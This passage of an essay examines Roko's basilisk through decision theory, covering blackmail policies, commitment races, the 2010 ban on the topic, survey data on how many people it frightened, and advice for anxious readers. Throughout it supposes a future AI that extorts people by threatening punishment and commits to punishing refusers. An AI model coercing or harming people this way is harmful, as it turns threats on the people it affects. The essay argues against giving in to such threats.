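| All | 11 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pay |
| Half | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $100 | Refuse |
| Half | 1 in 2,000 | $500 | $500 | Either |
| Half | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | Pay |
| Half | Half | $500 | $500,000 | Pay |

In general, refusing is the better policy if the share of refusers threatened, divided by the share of payers threatened, is less than the demand divided by the damage. In the last row, the blackmailer can't tell payers from refusers, so a reputation for refusing doesn't deter threats, and an agent who follows FDT pays like anyone else.

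Unlike a victim of mechanical blackmail, who pays only if a letter comes, a donor who complies with Roko's basilisk gives up her money as soon as she hears the argument, whether or not any AI ever makes the threat. In the earlier model, where a hearer loses 5 by complying and 100 if the AI punishes her, refusing is better if there is less than a 5% chance that the AI would punish *a person with a policy of refusing*. This chance may be much smaller than the chance that it would punish someone who might have complied, since it has less to gain. But a larger penalty lowers the threshold. If the penalty is a billion, the chance has to be below 5 in a billion.

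### After the letter has come

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the advice to refuse blackmail "insane". Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep it secret if you pay him $1 once. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may seldom get blackmailed, but you *are* being blackmailed, and he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In his example, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a refuser can end up in this position. You are also certain never to face a similar choice again, so refusing won't deter other blackmailers.

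The LessWrong post *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* argues that people who would refuse the blackmail never get the letter if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, and rarely get it if she predicts well. Comparing the two theories only among people who have received the letter is therefore misleading.

In the case where the blackmailer threatens half of the payers and 1 refuser in 10,000, 5,000 out of 10,000 payers get letters and lose $1,000 each, or $5,000,000 in total. Out of 10,000 refusers, one gets a letter and loses $1,000,000. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about which ones matter. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the totals that refusing is the better way to decide, while Schwarz focuses on the one unlucky refuser, who could have saved $999,000 by paying.

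Schwarz and the defenders of FDT might settle the matter by agreeing on how to measure a theory's success. Schwarz would compare the theories' results across a wide range of choices, however each choice came about, and he thinks CDT usually does better on that measure. Defenders of FDT would count how often people end up facing bad choices in the first place. Caspar Oesterheld, quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong reply, thinks agreeing on a measure is probably just as hard as agreeing on a decision theory. Schwarz says neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

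A commenter on Schwarz's post passed on another reply, that the person reading the letter can't be sure she is real. A good predictor works out what she would do by imagining her holding the letter. If she refuses, she is probably only the imagined version, and her refusal keeps the real one safe. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. This seems right if the blackmailer is human, because a human doesn't create a conscious victim by wondering whether someone will pay.

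In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz argues that FDT therefore requires him to have children, although he already exists and will be worse off. The LessWrong reply objects that comparing him with a man who follows CDT is unfair unless each man's father followed the same theory as his son. The man who follows CDT would then probably not have been born. This makes the comparison fairer, but it is still odd for a living man to choose misery in order to have been born.

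Schwarz grants that a tendency to refuse blackmail is useful, and suggests a simpler way to get it. Someone with a strong sense of pride might rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than give in. Refusing is then the better outcome for him, so he can follow CDT and still be a poor target. The LessWrong reply objects that this changes the problem instead of solving it. But many people who refuse threats in real life are proud in this way, and their pride gives them a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. In the model with a penalty of 100, a hearer who would count giving in as a loss of more than 100 should refuse even if she were certain of punishment, though few people are proud enough for this to work against a penalty of a billion.

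According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people in the rationality community take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. A hearer who is unsure which side is right can't be sure that a policy of refusing threats will protect them. Still, the policy is easier to defend before a threat arrives than after, because Parfit and Schwarz both accept that a person can benefit from being someone who refuses.

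### Threats, offers and warnings

To refuse threats as a policy, a person has to be able to recognise one. On a natural definition, a threat leaves her worse off than if the other party had done nothing, and an offer leaves her better off. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong post, questions this baseline. Once somebody has made a threat, the outcome in which he did nothing is no longer available, so it is unclear why it should affect the choice between those that remain. Without some baseline, though, a neighbour who refrains from blowing up your car would count as giving you a present.

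Doing nothing also seems to be the wrong baseline in some cases. One commenter imagines a stranger who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if you give him $1,000. By that baseline he is making you an offer, since the child would drown if he did nothing, but it feels like blackmail because he ought to save the child anyway. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering lives.

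Another commenter suggests telling threats from offers by asking what the other person would do if he thought you couldn't respond to incentives. A man who demands money not to blow up your car would then leave the car alone, so he is threatening you. A baker would still keep her bread, so she is making an offer. The stranger at the pond is harder to classify, because he is blackmailing you if he would then save the child anyway, but trading if he would walk on. By this test, Roko's AI is making a threat if it would leave people alone whenever punishment could not have influenced them.

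A blackmailer could try to pass the test by training himself to enjoy blowing up cars. He would then do it whether or not you could respond, so his threat would have become a warning. The commenter replies that the blackmailer would not have changed himself in this way unless he expected you to respond, so you can still treat it as a threat. But you would need to know how he came to enjoy it, and ignoring a man with a bomb because of his history is a serious risk.

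Ignoring a genuine warning gains nothing. If a robber would rather shoot a witness than risk arrest, a victim's reputation for courage won't stop him. Some threats are also unwise to ignore. A city may spend more on pursuing an unpaid parking fine than the fine is worth, which makes the fine a threat by Parfit's definition. But the city also wants to deter other drivers, so one driver's refusal to pay won't change its policy. A sensible person would therefore ignore only threats that someone makes because they expect her, or people who decide as she does, to give in.

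Parfit's definition also applies to some kinds of resistance. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one announces that he will reject any share smaller than half. Rejecting a smaller share would leave both with nothing, so he has made a threat. Many people would call his demand fair and a demand for $9 extortionate, but they are relying on a standard of fairness that the definition doesn't supply.

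### Races to commit first

If being known to hold firm is an advantage, both sides will want that reputation. Suppose either person dividing the $10 can bind himself in advance to accept no less than $9.

| | The other is flexible | The other is bound to $9 |
|---|---|---|
| You are flexible | You $5, other $5 | You $1, other $9 |
| You are bound to $9 | You $9, other $1 | Nothing for either |

You do better by binding yourself if there is less than an 80% chance that the other person has done the same. If neither can see what the other has done, there is a stable outcome in which each binds himself 80% of the time. They then fail to agree in 64% of cases and receive an average of $1.80 each, although they could have had $5 each if both had stayed flexible.

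If commitments are visible, whoever commits first wins, so each side has a reason to commit quickly. Parfit's slave won his freedom partly because he was quick. Parfit remarks that the master had foolishly not threatened to ignore any change in the slave's dispositions. If the master had committed himself to keep making threats and carrying them out, however the slave changed, the slave would have lost his life by becoming a threat-ignorer.

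An AI could try the same thing by committing itself to punish everyone who refuses, without first considering whether they can be influenced. If a hearer had also committed herself to refusing, then in the earlier model she would lose 100 and the AI would lose only 2 for each person it punished. FDT does not show which of them should have given way, because each can say that its own policy would have been best if the other had adapted to it.

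The AI's commitment to punish is still more reckless than the hearer's commitment to refuse. A hearer who refuses all threats loses nothing unless someone threatens her, but an AI that punishes all refusers loses something each time it meets one. The AI would also have to commit without checking who donated, since by the time it exists, people will already have given their money or kept it. A blackmailer who ignores whether his victims will pay may sometimes win, but he can't expect to do well against people who have already refused.

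### Refusing some of the time

Flat refusal wastes a great deal when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky's fiction contains a more flexible rule. Suppose two people have done equal work for a prize of $10, and one proposes to keep $6 and give the other $4. The second person thinks $5 each would be fair, so he accepts with a probability just under 5/6, and if he refuses, both get nothing. The proposer's expected share is then slightly less than $5 (5/6 of $6), so she would have done better to propose an even split.

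The same method works for other demands. These are the figures at the limit, where the proposer would gain nothing by asking for more than half:

| Proposer demands | Chance of accepting | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

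If the proposer sincerely believes $6 is her fair share, the two will still reach a deal about five times in six. The responder loses less than he would by always refusing, and he gives her no reason to exaggerate. The rule works less well when people's ideas of fairness are far apart, as the last row shows. He could reduce the waste by adjusting his idea of fairness whenever talks fail, but then a greedy proposer could train him to accept less.

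A hearer could apply the rule to the basilisk. In the earlier model, threatening her isn't worthwhile for the AI if she complies with a probability below one sixth. But if the AI threatened her anyway, complying at close to that rate would only reduce her average loss from 100 to about 84. And the more the AI gained from compliance, the less often she could comply without making the threat worthwhile. Partial refusal makes sense in bargaining because a deal creates something to share. Roko's AI offers her nothing except not being punished, so she has little reason to comply even some of the time.

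### Is it too late to adopt a policy?

Most people who hear of the basilisk have never had a policy about threats from future machines, and it may seem too late to adopt one after learning the argument. A commitment protects someone by changing what a threatener expects of her. If he has already decided what to do, a new commitment can't change his decision, and keeping that commitment will only add to her losses. A CDT agent reasons this way about retro blackmail, and Schwarz says something similar about the letter.

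*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the case for late commitment, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in one box only if she predicts that the player will take just that box on seeing it full. A player who has made no commitment sees the million, realises that she would have liked to commit herself to leaving the other $1,000, and leaves it. She does as well as someone who committed herself years ago. If the predictor is accurate, the player's decision does not come too late, because it is the one the predictor foresaw. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly hold that an agent who follows FDT never needs to bind herself, because she always acts as she would have bound herself to act.

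This defence works only if the prediction took the victim's late change of mind into account. Suppose a blackmailer chose a woman because she was timid at twenty, and she has since read some decision theory and resolved never to pay. He based his prediction on her timidity, not her present reasoning. Refusing him now will ruin her, and it did nothing to make him less likely to choose her. The AI in the retro blackmail case was safer, because the researcher had its whole program and could work out how it would reason later.

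The hearer of Roko's argument is in a better position than either of them because she hasn't received a letter. The AI doesn't exist yet and has decided nothing, so her refusal will be part of the history it considers when it chooses. Even a causal decision theorist can therefore adopt a policy before the AI decides. If Alice would keep her money whatever program she found, Bob would gain nothing by being ready to punish her and would lose 1 by punishing her. He should leave her alone even if he follows a logical decision theory.

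The AI might instead adopt a single policy for everyone who hears the argument. Her refusal alone would then not protect her, and in the model the AI would still gain from the threat unless at least five sixths of hearers refused. If she follows FDT, she can treat her decision as settling what everyone who reasons the same way will do. That group may be small, but people who laugh at the basilisk or forget about it also help her, because they keep their money too.

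She doesn't need a strong will, either, because the AI would respond only to what she did. Spending the money on a new boiler would count as refusing even if she had never vowed to resist, and a vow would make no difference if she later sent the money.

Parfit's objection to the man with the coconut doesn't show that she should comply. That man knew that refusing would kill him, but she faces only a chance that an AI would punish her even though the threat couldn't influence her. It might do so because it had blindly committed itself to punishing people who refused, or because it enjoyed punishing them. A policy of refusal can't remove that chance, and if the penalty is large enough, she still has to decide how much weight to give the chance.

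## Is refusing to think about the threat a good defence?

A hearer might hope to avoid the threat by not thinking about it. An acausal threat is supposed to work only on people who model the threatener in detail. If she never does that, she won't have accurately predicted what the AI will do, so it has nothing to gain by punishing her.

People can sometimes protect themselves from ordinary extortion in a similar way. Schelling pointed out that being unreachable can help, because a kidnapper can't demand a ransom from a family that never answers the phone. The family also needs the kidnapper to realise this, preferably before he takes anyone. The hearer has an advantage over the family, since the AI hasn't chosen its policy yet.

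### Why Yudkowsky deleted the post

Yudkowsky recommended this defence in his angry reply to Roko in July 2010. He called Roko an idiot, told readers not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in detail, and announced that he was banning the post. He said he wanted to spare people nightmares and avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out their threats against anyone who had thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about them in such detail would know enough to succeed. The ban lasted about five years.

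In the same reply he suggested a remedy that doesn't require anyone to control their thoughts. A friendly AI could cancel out whatever people did in response to real blackmail, such as a frightened donor's help to a cruel AI, so that no blackmailer would gain by it. But this protects people only if a friendly AI exists and is powerful enough to cancel those effects.

Yudkowsky explained his motives more fully on Reddit in 2014. He said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that Roko had promptly published an idea he believed would get its readers tortured. Yudkowsky had never thought Roko was right about an AI with humanity's extrapolated values, but he was afraid that somebody might turn the argument into a version that worked. He thought that reading about it could not benefit anyone, so it should not be spread, however improbable the danger was. He pointed out that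 in "BLIT" the people who paint the deadly images on walls are the villains.

His claim that the post had no possible benefit is open to question, because Roko was trying to point out a flaw in a proposed AI. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* argued that anyone who might build such an AI needed to know about the flaw, and that LessWrong was then the main place to discuss it. Bensinger replied that people should first raise a risky idea in private. The commenter asked whom Roko could have told, since nobody had a list of everyone who might build an AI.

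The commenter is right that designers need to be told about a design flaw. But Bensinger also noted that Roko's main complaint was that a utilitarian AI might do terrible things for the greater good, and Roko could have made that point with an example that didn't seem to threaten his readers.

### Did LessWrong believe it?

Many people took the ban as proof that Yudkowsky and his forum accepted Roko's argument. According to Bensinger, other users quickly rejected the argument, but the ban then gave them little opportunity to explain their views. The 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community asked whether the argument was correct. Of the 1,469 people who answered, 72% said no, and another 23% said yes but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Only 75 people, or 5%, simply said yes, and eight of those had already said they didn't know what the thought experiment was.

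Not everyone thought the idea was ridiculous. One of Bensinger's commenters said that many users found something like it plausible, and that Yudkowsky would hardly have banned the topic otherwise. Yudkowsky's first reply supports this, since he wrote that Roko had "potentially" given superintelligences more reason to do extremely evil things. He rejected Roko's argument but thought a related one might work, and his 2014 account is consistent with that.

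### What the ban achieved

An information hazard is information that can harm people if it is known or spread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, applied it to true information, such as instructions for making a weapon. If Roko's argument is false, it isn't a hazard in Bostrom's sense, although it can still frighten people.

Bostrom wrote that "in many cases, the best response is no response", meaning that people should carry on as though there were no hazard. Yudkowsky instead drew attention to the idea and made it look forbidden by shouting at Roko and then deleting a discussion that people had already read. Public attempts to suppress information often have this result, known as the Streisand effect after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

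For several years RationalWiki was the main source on the affair. Its editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and took his argument as support for Yudkowsky's project. In the 2016 survey, only about 20% of those who had read the argument said they had read it in Roko's post. Almost as many had read it on RationalWiki, and others had come across it on Reddit, in the news or in a web comic.

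These figures don't show how many people would have heard of the basilisk without the ban. One of Bensinger's commenters warned against concluding that censorship usually fails, because nobody hears about it when it works. On Reddit, moderators can remove a comment without telling its author, who still sees it on the page. The commenter said a program had removed every post about Tesla from a large technology forum for more than a year before anyone noticed. So the ban may have failed because it was so public. Yudkowsky could have removed the post quietly and written to Roko in private, although some readers would probably still have asked where it had gone.

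### Arnold's argument

In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raymond Arnold argues that frightened readers should stop thinking about such threats, whether or not the threats are real:

1. Either acausal threats against humans are a real danger, or they aren't.
2. If they are, thinking about them is dangerous, so you shouldn't do it.
3. If they aren't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time.
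4. Either way, you should think about something else.

The argument is attractive because a person can accept it without knowing any decision theory. But similar reasoning is plainly bad in other cases. Suppose a woman finds a lump and tells herself that if it is serious, thinking about it will only frighten her, and if it is harmless, worrying is a waste of time. She has left out the possibility that it is serious and a doctor can treat it.

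Arnold's argument leaves out the same kind of possibility, although he mentions it earlier in the post. He lists four hypotheses that a worried reader should consider: that acausal extortion is unlikely, that it is likely but there are practical ways to prevent it, that it is likely and there are no practical ways to prevent it, and that it is likely and thinking about it makes things worse. If the second is true, thinking about the threat might be worthwhile.

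The reasoning about rival AIs applies here too. If thinking about the threat is even slightly more likely to save a hearer from punishment than to bring punishment on her, a large enough penalty makes thinking about it worthwhile. So she can't avoid the problem of enormous penalties by refusing to think about the threat.

She does have a reason to doubt that thinking could save her. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI has a motive to punish only people who have modelled it in detail, so anyone who hasn't is already safe. But in Roko's version, donors who kept their money could still be punished even if they forgot about the AI. Roko also thought that they could help themselves by changing its design or promising it their lottery winnings. Arnold's argument is therefore much stronger against a threat that applies only to people who think about it than against the one Roko described.

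Even if a useful precaution exists, a frightened person may not be the right one to look for it. When Wei Dai commented that AIs might one day extort each other, Arnold agreed that the subject deserves research but didn't recommend it to anyone in distress. He compared them to someone who badly wants to text their ex at two in the morning, just after a breakup. Texting an ex is sometimes a good idea, but probably only after the urge has weakened.

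Arnold found it harder to explain why people shouldn't treat all talk of dangerous AI in this way. He thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and he wants people to take that in, grieve if they need to, and then do whatever seems right. But he admits that a newcomer may find the arguments for this danger as bewildering as those for the basilisk. One commenter suggested asking whether you can do anything useful. Many questions would be very important if anyone knew how to make progress on them, but it is reasonable to leave them alone until somebody does. This is a better reason than Arnold's to stop thinking about the basilisk, because it takes account of possible precautions and explains why most people needn't look for them.

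### How much thought is too much?

A person can't follow Arnold's advice without thinking about the threat a little, because she has to know roughly what it is and why thinking about it might be dangerous before she can decide to stop. That much thought does no harm if the danger begins only when she models the AI in detail, but nobody can tell her how much detail is too much, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that he wasn't sure he knew.

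If the limit is far beyond any human, as Arnold believes, she can safely think about the basilisk as much as she likes. If a short argument about incentives is enough, as the April 2026 LessWrong post claims, she passed the limit as soon as she understood Roko's argument, and stopping now won't protect her. Refusing to think protects her only if the limit lies somewhere between what she has already thought and what she would think if she carried on. I see no particular reason to put it there, but she can't rule it out, and she loses very little by stopping.

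The AI might try to prevent this escape by punishing people who deliberately looked away, as courts sometimes punish couriers who avoid finding out what is in their suitcases. But this extra threat could influence only people who had predicted it, and predicting it would require modelling the AI in more detail. The AI would gain nothing by punishing someone who had stopped thinking about it before that point.

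Refusing to think about the threat is also unnecessary for someone who would keep her money however long she thought about it. It is more useful to people who suspect they would give in.

### How many people has it frightened?

Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wanted to remain anonymous, had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. Roko also regretted the affair, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as saying, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, Singler writes that the post caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, but we can't infer from this how many people were affected or for how long.

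The 2016 survey asked people about the longest time they had ever spent worrying about the basilisk:

| Longest period of worry | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
| An hour or less | 711 |
| A day to a week | 80 |
| A month or more | 13 |

About nine in ten of the survey respondents who had worried about the basilisk did so for no more than an hour, and fewer than one in a hundred of all respondents had worried for a month or more. People with an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely than others to have felt anxious about it. However, anyone who had left the community because of the basilisk would probably not have taken the survey, and a few of the answers may have been jokes.

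Arnold wrote in 2023 that about once a month LessWrong's moderators heard from a new user who was worried about the basilisk or something like it. He also knew around 100 people who took acausal trade seriously and weren't worried about extortion. Some were working on AI safety, and others were hiking, making music and holding down jobs. Their example shows that someone can take the ideas seriously and stay calm, but neither figure shows how often the ideas cause distress. Moderators hear only from people who write in, and a person who found the subject unbearable would be unlikely to stay among Arnold's friends.

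The most disturbing case involves Ziz LaSota, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 hoping to help save the world from AI. Beam's New York Times report, *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (2025), describes how she became the central figure of a small group that outsiders call the Zizians. Six people connected with the group's story have died violently, including a landlord, a US Border Patrol agent and two of the group's members. Prosecutors suggested that LaSota was behind the violence, but at the time of Beam's report they had not charged her with carrying out any of the killings. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported in November that LaSota would represent herself against federal gun charges.

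Beam writes that LaSota could not stop thinking about the basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe that if she persisted in trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat, in which an AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world, so she could not have satisfied both. Her version at least gives the AIs a simple motive, since an unfriendly AI would benefit if people stopped working against it. But it also assumes that all such AIs would cooperate and agree on whom to punish.

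Her fear shows that such ideas can take hold of someone, but it is weak evidence that they lead to violence. Beam says the killings seemed to have less to do with ideology than with revenge and mental health problems. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality and knew LaSota, partly blames a wider habit of saying that AI will bring either utopia or death for everyone, which she thinks is already partway to a doomsday cult. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated a 55% chance that LaSota would have led some other cult if she had never discovered rationalism. Nobody can check that figure, and even if it is right, her ideas may still have made a difference.

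### Trying not to think

It is hard to stop thinking about something on purpose. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked people to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear. They had to ring a bell whenever they thought of one, and they rang it repeatedly. When Wegner then asked them to think about the bear, they thought about it more than people who had been allowed to from the start. In a second experiment, this effect was weaker when people had a particular thing to think about instead, a red Volkswagen.

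A white bear isn't frightening, and later research has been more encouraging about suppression. In a 2023 study, Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson trained 120 people in 16 countries to block out particular thoughts, and about half of them practised on their own fears about the future. After three days those fears were less vivid and caused less anxiety, and they didn't come back more strongly. So people may be able to learn to suppress a fear, but someone who has just been told not to think about the basilisk hasn't had this training.

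She may also believe that each failure puts her in danger. One reader told Arnold that after about ten months of thinking about acausal extortion, their main anxiety was whether they had already thought about it in too much detail. This new fear came from the warning that was meant to protect people.

Many worried people do the opposite and look for one more rebuttal. Arnold says that when someone explains why they are safe, they often raise a special case the explanation didn't cover. He thinks they are in an anxiety loop, which more worrying only strengthens. Psychologists have described a similar pattern in people who are afraid of illness. In 1986 Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick argued that a doctor's reassurance relieves such patients for a while but helps keep the fear going, because they learn to deal with each new doubt by asking again.

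This could happen with the basilisk. A good rebuttal might lower someone's estimate of the danger from one in a thousand to one in a million, but it can't lower it to zero. If she won't stop until she is certain, no number of rebuttals will be enough, and she will also learn from them about versions of the threat she hadn't thought of. Arnold had included Andrew Critch's ideas about norms among distant civilisations partly to give anxious people something more pleasant to think about, but the reader who had worried for ten months found that these ideas made the subject "a bit more scary".

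Reading a rebuttal can still help some people. Someone who has heard only the popular version may be greatly relieved to learn that an AI would do better to bluff. But if a second and third explanation haven't helped, a fourth probably won't either.

Arnold's practical advice is to sleep, exercise, see friends and find something else interesting. He suggests asking a friend for one or two serious conversations about the basilisk, with the agreed aim of understanding it well enough to move on. He also recommends talking to a therapist, and a commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help with anxiety. Arnold guesses that over 30% of people who have been anxious about the basilisk for more than a month have symptoms of depression or anxiety that may need treatment. His advice is sensible for most persistent worries, but he says he doesn't know what works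 for this one, because he has never seen anyone go from being really worried about the basilisk to not being worried.

The writer Ozy Brennan, whom Beam interviewed about fears of an AI apocalypse, recommends "strategic hypocrisy", which means saving for retirement and having children if you want them, even if you think the world is about to end. Someone who fears the basilisk can do the same without first putting it out of her mind. If she lies awake worrying and then goes to her usual job in the morning, she has still refused to do what the threat demands.
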